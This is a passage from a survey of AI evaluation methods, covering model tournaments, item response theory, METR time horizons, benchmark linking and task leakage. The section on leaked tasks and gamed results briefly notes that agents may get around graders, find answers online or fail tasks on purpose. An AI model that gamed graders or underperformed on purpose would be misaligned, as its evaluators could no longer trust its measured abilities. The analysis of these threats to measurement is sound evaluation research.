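Khan, Alyahya and colleagues (2025) point out in *ZeroSumEval* that Elo updates ratings after each game, which suits human players because their skill changes over time, whereas a model's weights are fixed. They instead use Bradley-Terry, which fits all the results at once, so the order of the games doesn't matter. Chen and colleagues also use Bradley-Terry in a larger tournament of 18 models.

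### Whether a weakness recurs

A hit may reveal a real weakness, or the answerer may just have missed one odd question. To tell which, Chen and colleagues used the first two of each pair's four games to find the subjects in which each answerer failed, and the last two to see whether it failed again on new questions in those subjects.

When the same questioner returned to a subject where the answerer had failed before, the answerer failed 31.4% of the time, compared with 7.1% in subjects where it had not. When a different questioner asked the later question, the rates were 18.3% and 3.6%. The second comparison is better evidence because one questioner's habits can't explain it.

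But these figures don't show that the weaknesses are specific to a subject. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed about a third of all questions, so they probably make up much of the group with earlier failures, and they would fail more often in any subject. Some subjects are also harder than others. In separate single-subject tournaments, models answered 98.3% of questions correctly in the humanities and social sciences, but only 83.8% in mathematics. A better test would compare the same answerer across subjects, after adjusting for how hard each subject is for all answerers.

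The evidence that questioners pursue a weakness is also mixed. After a hit, the next question stayed in the same subject 20.2% of the time, compared with 4.0% after a correct answer. With six subjects, random choice would give about 17%. So the questioners mostly moved away from subjects where the answerer had succeeded, but they stayed in subjects where it had failed only slightly more often than chance.

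Instructing questioners to search broadly probably contributed to this. When Chen and colleagues removed most of the strategic advice, questioners stayed in the same subject after 35.6% of hits, up from 24.7% in a matched run with the advice. The hit rate barely changed, from 7.4% to 8.0%.

### Whether the questions get harder

LivingArena was close to saturation as a test of answering in its first tournament. Strong models mostly answered one another's questions correctly, even though they should have trouble with them if difficulty rises with the players. GPT-5.5, the best questioner, produced a hit in only 23.1% of its rounds, and the average was about 10%. GPT-5.5 also answered 98.6% of the questions it received correctly, missing about four out of roughly 300. Three models scored above 97%, and the differences between them are within sampling error.

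Khan and colleagues had found something similar with 13 earlier models. In their game MathQuiz, a model in the role of teacher writes a mathematics question for another model, the student. The harness checks the question in an unusual way:

1. It picks a random whole number up to 1,000 and tells the teacher to write a question with that answer. In one game the number was 439, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked for the smallest prime above 400 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 6 and 5 when divided by 7.
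2. It removes the number from the teacher's context and has the teacher solve its own question. If the teacher gets a different answer, it loses.
3. It gives the question to the student, which wins by answering correctly. In this game, Llama 3.1 405B failed after several attempts.

Students answered wrongly in fewer than 10% of games. The true share of hard and valid questions may be lower, because the check only shows that the teacher can reach the same answer twice. If the teacher makes the same mistake both times, the question passes the check and a student who answers correctly is marked wrong. On the other hand, students could try up to five times, which made them harder to stump.

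Models did even worse at creating security puzzles. In PyJail, a model builds a restricted Python environment and has to break out of it before its opponent tries. Models escaped from their own environments less than 2% of the time.

The Token Games uses newer models and a stricter check. Each puzzle is a short program that returns "true" or "false", and the solver has to find an input that makes it return "true". The setter must also submit its own solution. If that solution fails, the solver gets the point. If it works and the solver fails, the setter gets the point. If both succeed, the round is a draw.

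Henniger and Poesia ran 918 duels of 14 rounds each among 18 models and settings, for about $2,400. On average, setters won 16% of their rounds. The solvers' results imply that about 28% of the puzzles were invalid because the setter couldn't solve them itself. The remaining 56% were too easy to beat the opponent, so setters were more often too cautious than too ambitious.

GPT-5.4 was an exception and won 60.4% of its rounds as setter. GPT-5.5 came next at 38.2%, and most of the other models won fewer than 20%. But the scoring rule doesn't show how GPT-5.4 made its puzzles hard. It may have started from the answer, as BenchEvolver does, by choosing an input and then building a puzzle that hides it.

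The table compares the three contests.

| Contest | Check on the question | Rounds or games in which the setter stumped its rival |
|---|---|---|
| MathQuiz | The setter solves it again without the answer | Under 10% |
| LivingArena | Three model judges all accept it | 10% on average, 23.1% for the best setter |
| The Token Games | A program accepts the setter's solution | 16% on average, 60.4% for the best setter |

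These averages include weak setters and weak solvers. A more direct measure of difficulty is how often the strongest setters stump the strongest solvers. GPT-5.5 lost only about 12 of its 714 rounds as a solver in The Token Games, which suggests that most of its rivals' puzzles were far too easy for it. GPT-5.4's puzzles may have been harder. It set only 42 of the 714, and if those included all 12 that GPT-5.5 failed to solve, it stumped GPT-5.5 29% of the time.

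*MathDuels* (2026) reports this kind of comparison for models that write mathematics problems for one another. When two strong new models joined, the previous top three solvers failed their problems 3.4 times as often as problems from the other 17 participants (about 27% of the time, compared with 8.0%). This is the best evidence that difficulty rises when stronger models enter. However, 39% of the valid problems were solved by every model other than the author, so a large part of the test did not show how the models differ.

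There is less evidence that a fixed set of players makes the questions harder over time. In SKATE, Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 wrote harder questions as the game went on, judging by their rivals' falling scores. But in a separate comparison with four models, giving setters more information about earlier questions and results had little effect on the ranking. *AutoCode* (2025) found that models writing programming problems tend to combine known techniques, and that they add little difficulty when the seed problem is already very hard.

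The difficulty of a contest therefore depends on a few strong setters and on who checks the questions. A judge that can't follow a correct but difficult proof may reject the question, so a panel like LivingArena's could keep the questions from getting much harder than its judges can handle. Checking by running a program avoids that limit, but only some tasks can be checked this way.

### When the opponents' play is the test

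In Agent Island, the *Survivor* game, the other players' moves make the game hard, so a strong player can challenge its rivals without knowing how to write a test. A player can't submit an invalid question, and no judge has to work out the right answer.

The drawback is that a loss is hard to interpret, because an agent that gets voted out may have argued badly, chosen the wrong ally or been unlucky in its opponents. When a model fails a LivingArena question, by contrast, the tester can inspect and reuse that specific question.

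Murphy rates the players with a Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to games with more than two players. Each player has a skill λ, and its chance of winning a game is its λ divided by the sum of all seven players' λ. GPT-5.5, with a skill of 5.64, would win 48% of games against six players whose skill is 1. It actually won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%.

The formula doesn't correct for the voters' preference for finalists from their own provider. That preference was strongest for OpenAI's models, at 15.7 percentage points, and the top four models in the ranking all come from OpenAI. Some of their lead may therefore be due to the number of OpenAI models among the voters. GPT-5.5's lead over the second-placed GPT-5.2 is less likely to be due to this preference, since both would benefit from it.

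### What a relative rating leaves out

All of these ratings describe how players compare with one another. In the Elo formula, only the difference between two ratings matters, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction. Doubling every skill in Agent Island would not change any prediction either. The tester therefore has to fix the scale arbitrarily. Henniger and Poesia set Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1000 because its name comes first in the alphabet, and *MathDuels* sets a version of Grok 4.1 Fast to 1500.

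As a result, the same rating can mean different things in different tournaments. GPT-5.5 had a rating of 1688 in LivingArena's main tournament. In the tournament with 18 models, GPT-5.6 Sol had 1688 and GPT-5.5 had 1667. GPT-5.5's rating was lower because the pool of players and the method of calculation had changed, not because the model had become worse.

A relative rating can't show whether the players are all good or all bad. Gould and colleagues describe two SKATE questions, one that every model always answered correctly and one that no model ever did. Both questions produce only draws and affect the ratings in the same way. If every model doubled its success rate on real programming jobs but the results of their games stayed the same, the ratings would not change.

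Rankings also depend on the rules of the game. Claude Opus 4.8 came third of 18 in The Token Games and 13th of 18 in LivingArena's larger tournament. The Token Games ranking agrees fairly well with several standard benchmarks, with rank correlations between 0.69 and 0.84. LivingArena's correlation with MMLU-Pro is only 0.31, based on six models. Chen and colleagues argue that LivingArena measures something the benchmarks miss, but noise and the uneven reasoning settings could also produce a low correlation.

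Even within one game, a rating may not reflect the ability a tester cares about. Henniger and Poesia ran GPT-5.5 a second time with low reasoning effort. In that run, it solved 89.3% of valid puzzles, while Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 69.5%. It also stumped its rivals in 9.5% of rounds, compared with 1.8% for Haiku. Yet it was rated 739 and Haiku 1000, which under the Elo formula means Haiku should win about 82% of their duels.

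The likely explanation is that low-effort GPT-5.5 kept setting puzzles that it couldn't solve itself, losing a point each time, while Haiku stuck to easy ones. This difference affects the duel rating, and it may matter to people who want a model to write tests or who study which challenges a model sets itself. But a tester who only wants to know which model solves more puzzles would pick the wrong one from the rating alone, so she also needs the solving rate, the setting rate and the share of invalid puzzles.

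## Locating the frontier and keeping scores comparable

A tournament rating can change just because different models entered, as GPT-5.5's did in LivingArena. A tester can get a steadier score by measuring each agent against tasks whose difficulty she has worked out. When she replaces easy tasks with harder ones, she has to put the new scores on the old scale. Otherwise, she can't tell whether a lower score comes from a weaker agent or a harder test.

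### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, is the simplest model in item response theory. It gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty, and it predicts the agent's chance of passing from the difference:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

An agent's chance of success is 50% when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher, 88% at two units and 95% at three. The agent's frontier is the range of tasks whose difficulty is within about two units of its ability. Across that range, its success rate falls from 88% to 12% as the tasks get harder.

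A task's information about the agent is P(1 − P), where P is the agent's chance of passing, so it is highest when P is 50%. The standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. If the agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 40 tasks, the total is 40 × 0.25 = 10 and the standard error is 0.32. If the chance is 95%, the total falls to 1.9 and the standard error rises to 0.73, and the tester would need about 211 of these easier tasks to match the precision of the 40 harder ones.

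Near the top of the scale, a large difference in ability changes the percentage only slightly, so a high score gives a less precise estimate of ability even though the percentage itself has a smaller standard error. On 40 tasks, the standard error is 3.4 points for a score of 95% and 7.9 points for a score of 50%. If the agent that passed 98 of 100 tasks had a 98% chance on each, those 100 tasks gave about as much information about its ability as eight tasks at its frontier would have.

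In the Rasch model, every task separates strong agents from weak ones equally well. The two-parameter model instead gives each task its own discrimination, a, which multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty. The information becomes a²P(1 − P), so for an agent that passes half the time, a task with a discrimination of 2 gives as much information as four tasks with a discrimination of 1.

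Both models describe an agent's ability with one number. So if one agent is better at algebra and another at reading charts, which one gets the higher ability estimate depends on the mix of tasks.

### Choosing the next task

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, built an adaptive test for language models based on the two-parameter model. They estimated every question's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 models on a public leaderboard. After each answer, they updated their estimate of the tested model's ability and picked the unused question that gives the most information at that ability. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same selection rule to safety tests.

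Hofmann and colleagues tested six models on six benchmarks, using between 61 and 94 saved versions from each model's training. They checked how well a result on one benchmark predicted a model's rank on another benchmark of the same skill. They also measured how much scores jumped from one saved version to the next. The table gives the results with 100 questions, and lower numbers are better.

| Method | Average error in predicted rank | Variation between versions |
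|---|---|---|
| Random questions, scored by percentage correct | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| Random questions, scored by estimated ability | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| Adaptive questions, scored by estimated ability | 8.7 | 6.1 |

Most of the improvement in prediction came from scoring by ability, and most of the reduction in score variation came from adaptive selection. With 500 questions, adaptive selection barely improved prediction further (8.3 compared with 8.4), but it cut the variation in scores by more than half.

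Hofmann and colleagues also tried ending the test once the standard error fell below the average gap between neighboring models on the leaderboard. For one model on HellaSwag, where models choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, this took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through. An agent that passes nearly every task may use up the pool before its estimate is that precise.

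Adaptive selection also avoided most mislabeled questions. On MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabeled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set. Strong models do no better than weak ones on a question with the wrong reference answer, so its discrimination is low and the procedure rarely picks it.

But this protection comes from the earlier models' results, and a newly written task has none. Hofmann and colleagues also point out that all the questions that none of the 102 models answered correctly get the same maximum difficulty. A better model would quickly reach those questions, and the procedure would have no basis for choosing among them. A frontier evaluation needs these tasks, so the tester has to keep adding results from stronger agents. If every available agent fails a task, she has to find its difficulty in some other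 way.

### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. Its time horizon for an agent is the length of task that the agent completes half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. METR runs the agent about eight times on each task, then fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. We can write the curve as

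P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(log h − log t)))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's horizon, and a sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is close to the Rasch model, with log h as the agent's ability and log t as the task's difficulty. A new task therefore has a difficulty before any agent attempts it, and results from different years share a unit that people understand.

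*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The last figure means that Opus 4.6 would fail about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, not that it can work unsupervised for that long.

On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR has treated estimates above 16 hours as unreliable for version 1.1 of its task suite. The longest tasks in that suite take people about 30 hours, according to Lee, and there are few long ones. To find where success falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks on both sides of that point.

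Suppose an agent passes 80% of two-hour tasks and 60% of eight-hour tasks. The curve through those two points reaches 50% at about 14 hours. If the agent passes 70% of the eight-hour tasks instead, the curve is flatter and reaches 50% at about 71 hours. With 30 eight-hour tasks, three extra passes would make that difference.

METR's results for Opus 4.6 show the same problem. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the estimate literally. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved an earlier estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

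The statistical method also affects scores more near the top of the suite. In March 2026, METR reported that fixing a mistake in regularization had lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. Regularization is a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming extreme.

Many of the human times are uncertain too. When METR (2026) released version 1.1 in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour.

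ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. METR had averaged only the successful human attempts, and accounting for failed ones raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. But the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor does not change their growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger programmers for the harder tasks, which could distort the growth rate as well as the horizons.

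Human time may also be a poor guide to what is hard for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The resulting estimates predicted held-out results better than the standard ones did. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so a jump in the horizon over that range can greatly exaggerate how much an agent has improved. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both multiply the horizon by ten.

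METR has since published results from a newer suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The 16-hour limit applies to the older suite, so it doesn't rule out this result. But the human times for the longest new tasks are estimates, so the new horizons may depend even more on such estimates.

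In one of the open-ended tasks, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Usefulness is a much higher standard than the readability check in Automated Capability Discovery.

### Linking an old test to a new one

If one agent scores 60% on an old test and another scores 50% on a harder version, we can't tell which is better until we know how much harder the new version is. The tester needs an anchor, which is a task or system that stays the same across both versions.

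Suppose an anchor agent passes 73% of the old tasks and 50% of the new ones. Under the Rasch model, the new tasks are one unit harder. A second agent that passes 73% of the new tasks is two units above the old tasks, so it should pass 88% of the old tasks.

The tester could instead keep some old tasks in the new version as anchors. This saves her from rerunning old agents, but the tasks can leak, and they give little information once agents pass nearly all of them. Anchor agents can become unavailable when companies withdraw old models. This is partly why METR re-estimated only 14 of its original 33 models for version 1.1.

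### A benchmark that hardens as an agent improves

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used one agent at a time to link versions of a changing benchmark. The agent proves mathematical statements in Lean, a proof checker, and rewrites its own prompts, tools and working methods. Each generation produces up to three new agents. A fixed program checks every proof, so an agent can't raise its score just by claiming success.

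The benchmark always has 76 tasks, drawn from three levels of difficulty. The easiest are short warm-up statements, the middle level comes from a benchmark called miniF2F, and the hardest are problems from the Putnam competition for university students. The first agent solved 28 of the initial 76. After each generation, the system takes the agent with the highest score, called the champion, and updates the benchmark:

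1. If the champion solved less than 30% of the tasks, the benchmark stays the same.
2. Otherwise, the system retires up to six tasks that every agent in the generation solved.
3. It replaces each retired task with one from the next level if the champion has solved at least 70% of the current level. If not, the replacement comes from the same level. The system recalculates the champion's rate after each replacement and counts the new task as unsolved, which keeps the benchmark from hardening too quickly.
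4. It runs the champion on the new benchmark and updates a difficulty coefficient, c:

c_new = c_old × r_old / r_new

Here, r_old and r_new are the champion's solve rates before and after the change. An agent's adjusted score is its solve rate times the current c. For example, the champion of generation 9 solved 25 tasks, and c then rose from 2.07 to 2.47, which implies that the champion solved about 21 tasks on the new benchmark (2.07 × 25/21 is 2.46). By design, the change does not affect the champion's adjusted score.

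The coefficient rose from 1 to 3.17 by generation 13 and stayed there until the run ended at generation 15. Li and colleagues also tested selected agents on 244 miniF2F problems that they never used to choose agents or update the benchmark. The table compares those results with the adjusted scores.

| Generation | Solve rate | c | Adjusted score | Held-out problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 1.00 | 0.37 | 12.7% |
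| 2 | 61.8% | 1.11 | 0.69 | 38.9% |
| 9 | 32.9% | 2.07 | 0.68 | 11.9% |
| 13 | 29.0% | 3.17 | 0.92 | 40.6% |
| 15 | 30.3% | 3.17 | 0.96 | 45.1% |

The agents from generations 2 and 9 had almost the same adjusted score, but the generation 2 agent solved more than three times as many held-out problems. The generation 9 agent did slightly worse on those problems than the original agent, even though its adjusted score was nearly twice as high. Without the held-out set, the tester would have seen no sign of this collapse. The next update used the generation 9 agent as its anchor, so every later adjusted score depends on that agent.

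The final agent scored 45.1%, while the best agent from a run with a fixed benchmark scored 32.0%. With 244 problems, the gap is about three standard errors, so the final agent is very probably better at this kind of problem. The evidence that the changing benchmark caused the improvement is weaker. Li and colleagues ran each method only once, and they tested nine agents from the changing-benchmark run but only two from the other. The changing-benchmark run had also reached 38.9% by generation 2, when c was only 1.11, so most of its lead appeared before the benchmark had changed much.

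### Testing the single anchor

The Rasch model predicts that harder tasks lower a weaker agent's solve rate by a larger factor than a stronger agent's, whereas multiplying every score by c assumes that the factor is the same for all agents. Suppose the tester replaces tasks of difficulty 0 with tasks of difficulty 1. The solve rate of an agent with an ability of 0 falls from 50% to 27%, which multiplies c by 1.86. The solve rate of an agent with an ability of 2 falls from 88% to 73%, which multiplies c by only 1.20. Both drops correspond to the same one-unit increase in difficulty on the ability scale.

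The ratio also makes c grow faster as the champion's solve rate falls. Losing four tasks after an update raises c by 9% if the champion had solved 47, but by 19% if it had solved 25. The champions' solve rates fell from about 62% in generation 2 to about 30% in generation 15, so part of the late rise in c comes from how the ratio is calculated.

Choosing the top scorer as the anchor probably inflates c further. The top scorer usually ranks first partly because it was lucky, so its score is likely to fall when the system runs it again, even if the benchmark stays the same. The formula would treat that fall as added difficulty.

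To estimate how large this effect might be, suppose three equally good agents each solve 18 of the 76 tasks every time and have a 50% chance of solving each of ten others. Each solves 23 tasks on average, but the best of the three averages 24.3. When the champion takes the test again, it averages 23, so c rises by nearly 6% although nothing has become harder. In the real run, c rose 11 times. Eleven false increases of this size would take it from 1 to about 1.8.

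The true inflation could be much smaller or larger, because Li and colleagues did not report repeated runs, though they note that the model's output varied on borderline problems even at its most deterministic setting. The system retires only tasks that every agent solved, and some of those successes may have been lucky too.

A tester could remove most of the champion's advantage by rerunning it on the old benchmark after choosing it and using the rerun's score as r_old. She should also run several agents of different strengths on both versions. If their scores imply different values of c, one coefficient can't describe the change.

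METR's move to version 1.1 shows how much the conversion factor between two scales can depend on the anchor model. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat. It then ran the 14 models on the new suite. For six of them, the table shows the factor for converting new horizons to the old scale if that model were the only anchor.

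| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Conversion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | 2.36 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 0.93 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 0.90 |

If the later GPT-4 were the only anchor, GPT-5's new horizon of 214 minutes would convert to 505 minutes on the old scale, where METR had measured 138. Most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, so some of this disagreement is due to chance. But the horizons of older models mostly fell and those of newer models mostly rose, which made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, although the two versions cover slightly different sets of models.

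METR changed the software that runs the evaluations at the same time. To separate the two effects, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, but the software accounted for a relatively small share of the overall change in horizons. A tester who changes the software and the tasks together needs this kind of comparison to know which change she is correcting for.

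### Linking many benchmarks at once

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index links whole benchmarks through the scores of many models. It fits a curve like the one in the two-parameter model to those scores, giving each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. An old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one can be linked through others in between even if no model took both, as long as some models took each neighboring pair.

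This avoids two of the problems with Li and colleagues' coefficient. An unusual result from one model has little influence when many others connect the same benchmarks, and the curve allows a harder benchmark to lower a weak model's score by a larger factor than a strong model's. But the index describes each model with one number, so if models improve faster at coding than at other work, the rise in the index will depend on how many coding benchmarks it includes. A new benchmark that only two or three models have taken is also poorly linked to the old ones, even if many models took those.

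People also use the index to estimate time horizons that METR hasn't measured. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, doubles with every five points on the index. Naam argues that these estimates are far too long for real work. He calculates that AI systems inside OpenAI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, and those inside Google on tasks that take about nine minutes. The horizons implied by the index were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

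Some of that gap arises because METR's times describe a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. Researchers also give AI systems vague or impossible requests, which Naam tried to correct for in OpenAI's figure. Even so, his comparison is a good reason not to read an index score as a length of real work. Benchmarks can agree closely with one another because they all use well-defined tasks that a program can check.

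### Filtering on one model's failures

A tester can make a test harder without writing new tasks by keeping only the tasks that a strong model fails. This biases the results against that model when it is compared with others.

Suppose models A and B each solve 60 of 100 tasks, and their successes are independent. The tester keeps only the 40 tasks that A fails. A now scores 0%, and B solves about 24 of the 40, or 60%. If she had kept the tasks that B fails instead, B would score 0% and A about 60%. The two models had the same score on the original test, so their ranking on the filtered test depends on which model was used to filter the tasks.

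The bias is smaller when models tend to fail the same tasks. If B also fails 30 of the 40 tasks that A fails, B scores 25% on the filtered set while A scores 0%. The filtered test is harder for both models, but it still makes B look better than A.

Running A again on the 40 tasks it failed shows how much of the filtering was luck. In an extreme case, A might have a 60% chance of passing each of the 100 tasks, so the 40 failures were pure chance. A would then pass about 60% of those 40 tasks on a second run, and the filter would have made the test no harder. If A still scores 0%, the tester has found tasks that A reliably fails, which are useful for studying A's weaknesses but not for ranking A against B.

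*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested such sets on 18 language models. It filtered datasets with a modified version of AFLite, a method that repeatedly trains simple classifiers on part of a dataset and removes the examples they predict most easily. The filtered sets were harder, and the models' rankings changed roughly as expected for a test with a larger share of difficult examples. The study also examined a smaller number of datasets that people had written to fool a particular model, as in Dynabench, and found signs that these lowered that model's scores more than those of other models.

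The filtered sets also raised the problem of examples whose answers people disagree on. According to the study, these can be valuable if the scoring accounts for the spread of human answers. But under ordinary grading with one reference answer, a model may lose credit for an answer that many people would give.

The study concludes that filtering can still be a reasonable way to build a harder test if researchers take care to avoid these problems. BenchEvolver's results support that view, because pass rates fell about as much for the other models as for the two it used to select problems.

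Adaptive selection under the Rasch model doesn't have this bias, even though it also uses a model's results to choose tasks. It picks each task before the model attempts it and counts the result whether the model passes or fails, whereas filtering keeps a task because the model has already failed it. The ability estimate also accounts for each task's difficulty, so a model isn't penalized for receiving harder ones.

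A tester who wants to filter tasks by whether models fail them should use models that she doesn't plan to rank. If she has to use the leading models, she can record which models' failures put each task into the set and leave that task out when she scores those models. The models will then be scored on different tasks, so she should compare their estimated abilities instead of their percentage scores.

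## Guarding against leaked tasks and gamed results

An estimate of an agent's frontier is accurate only if the agent passes the tasks it can solve and fails the ones it can't. An agent that has seen the answers or found a way around the grader may pass tasks it can't solve, and an agent could also fail tasks on purpose. Because an adaptive test uses each result to choose later tasks, a few misleading results can distort the rest of the test.

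### What can leak

Suppose a generator plants bugs in programs for a coding agent to fix, and one task involves a calendar that rejects February 29. The agent's training data could give it an unfair advantage in three ways:

- The data contains this exact task and its fix.
- The data contains a close variant, such as the same mistake in another calendar, so the agent only has to change a few names in a fix it remembers.
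- The data contains hundreds of other tasks from the same generator. The generator usually plants the bug in the most recently edited file, so the agent has learned to look there first.

An agent that has learned the generator's pattern does better on the test than it would on a real bug in an old file, even if it has never seen a calendar bug.

The table shows which leaks each defense stops.

| Defense | Exact task | Close variant | Generator's pattern |
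|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks newer than the training data | Yes, until a later model trains on them | No | No |
| Fresh random seeds | Yes | No | No |
| Private set | Yes, while it stays private | Only if nothing similar is public | Only if the generator is private too |
| Tasks created during the test | Mostly | No | Not if developers can run the generator |
| Future events | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Open problems | Yes, until someone solves them | Partly | Partly |

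A task is new only relative to a particular model. If it appeared in March, a model with training data up to January can't have seen it, but a model with data up to June may have. Comparing the two models on that task favors the second.

In WeightBench, by Marasini and colleagues, testers can regenerate each neural network from a new random seed and shuffle its neurons, so an agent can't rely on remembering where a fault was. But a new seed changes the details of a task and keeps its structure, so each version is a close variant of the last. The defense also works only if testers keep changing the seed, and all the published WeightBench results use seed 0.

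A task written during the test can still leak if the evaluator model writes it from memory, as GPT-4o may have done with its version of Einstein's riddle. Questions about future events avoid this problem. If a tester asks in March for June's inflation rate, no one has the answer yet. But an adaptive test built this way is very slow, because the tester has to wait for the figure before choosing the next question. An agent can also learn a pattern in how people write such questions, for example that the dramatic events they ask about usually don't happen by the deadline.

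Some leaks happen during the test itself. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, describe how an agent with web access can find the test's instructions or answers while it works. Testers can block outside access on websites they host themselves. On the live web, looking things up is part of the skill being tested, so the paper recommends dated tasks and answers. Inside a company, the answers may be in documents the agent can search, or developers may reuse the test's logs as training data. Reusing logs is especially risky for adaptive tests, because each round's logs record the tasks nearest the frontier.

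### Exact leaks in SWE-bench Verified

Each SWE-bench task comes from a resolved bug report in one of 12 public Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and its solution has to pass hidden tests written for the original fix. A model trained on public code has probably been trained on those fixes.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company first noticed the problem. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which wasn't in the bug report. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter had probably appeared in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software, so the model seems to have remembered the later release.

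OpenAI then tested three models for memorized tasks:

1. GPT-5 received a task's description, original fix and tests. It had up to 15 turns to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash about the task.
2. After each turn, a judge model rated how much specific information the questioned model had revealed.
3. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the information away in its questions. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

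All three models reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 gave the exact fix for one task after seeing a short piece of its description. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code verbatim, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a task's description and fix when given little more than its ID number.

This is strong evidence that the models had trained on some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could recite. It also doesn't show that a model used its memory whenever it passed. A tester could estimate the effect of memorization by comparing a model's results on tasks it can recite with its results on equally difficult tasks it can't.

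The same audit found many flawed tests, which is a separate problem. OpenAI selected 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that a correct fix didn't need. One test required a function named "get_annotation", a name that the bug report never mentioned.
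- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the task didn't describe. One original fix had resolved three bugs, and the task described only one of them.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, not to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If no agent could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. But the top ten agents in September 2026 together solved 91%, so they must have passed at least 37 of the flawed tasks. Some of those passes may be lucky guesses about an unstated requirement, and others may come from memory.

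The two problems make each other worse. An agent that remembers the original fix knows to call its function "get_annotation", while an equally good agent that hasn't seen the fix writes a working solution and fails because it uses a different name. OpenAI found that models were more likely to pass tasks they had seen. Fixing the tests would therefore remove part of the advantage from the leak, even if the tasks stayed public.

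OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed". For now, OpenAI recommends the public part of a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer leaks and no model that could recite a complete fix. In the longer term, it wants experts to write private tasks and trained reviewers to grade them. This would stop exact leaks, but it would be expensive, and reviewers would have to grade each new agent's work.

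### Problems that nobody has solved

If a problem has no known solution, a model can't have memorized one. Epoch AI used this principle to build a test from unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 that were open in August 2026. The test contains 68 mathematical statements, and an agent must prove or disprove each one in Lean.

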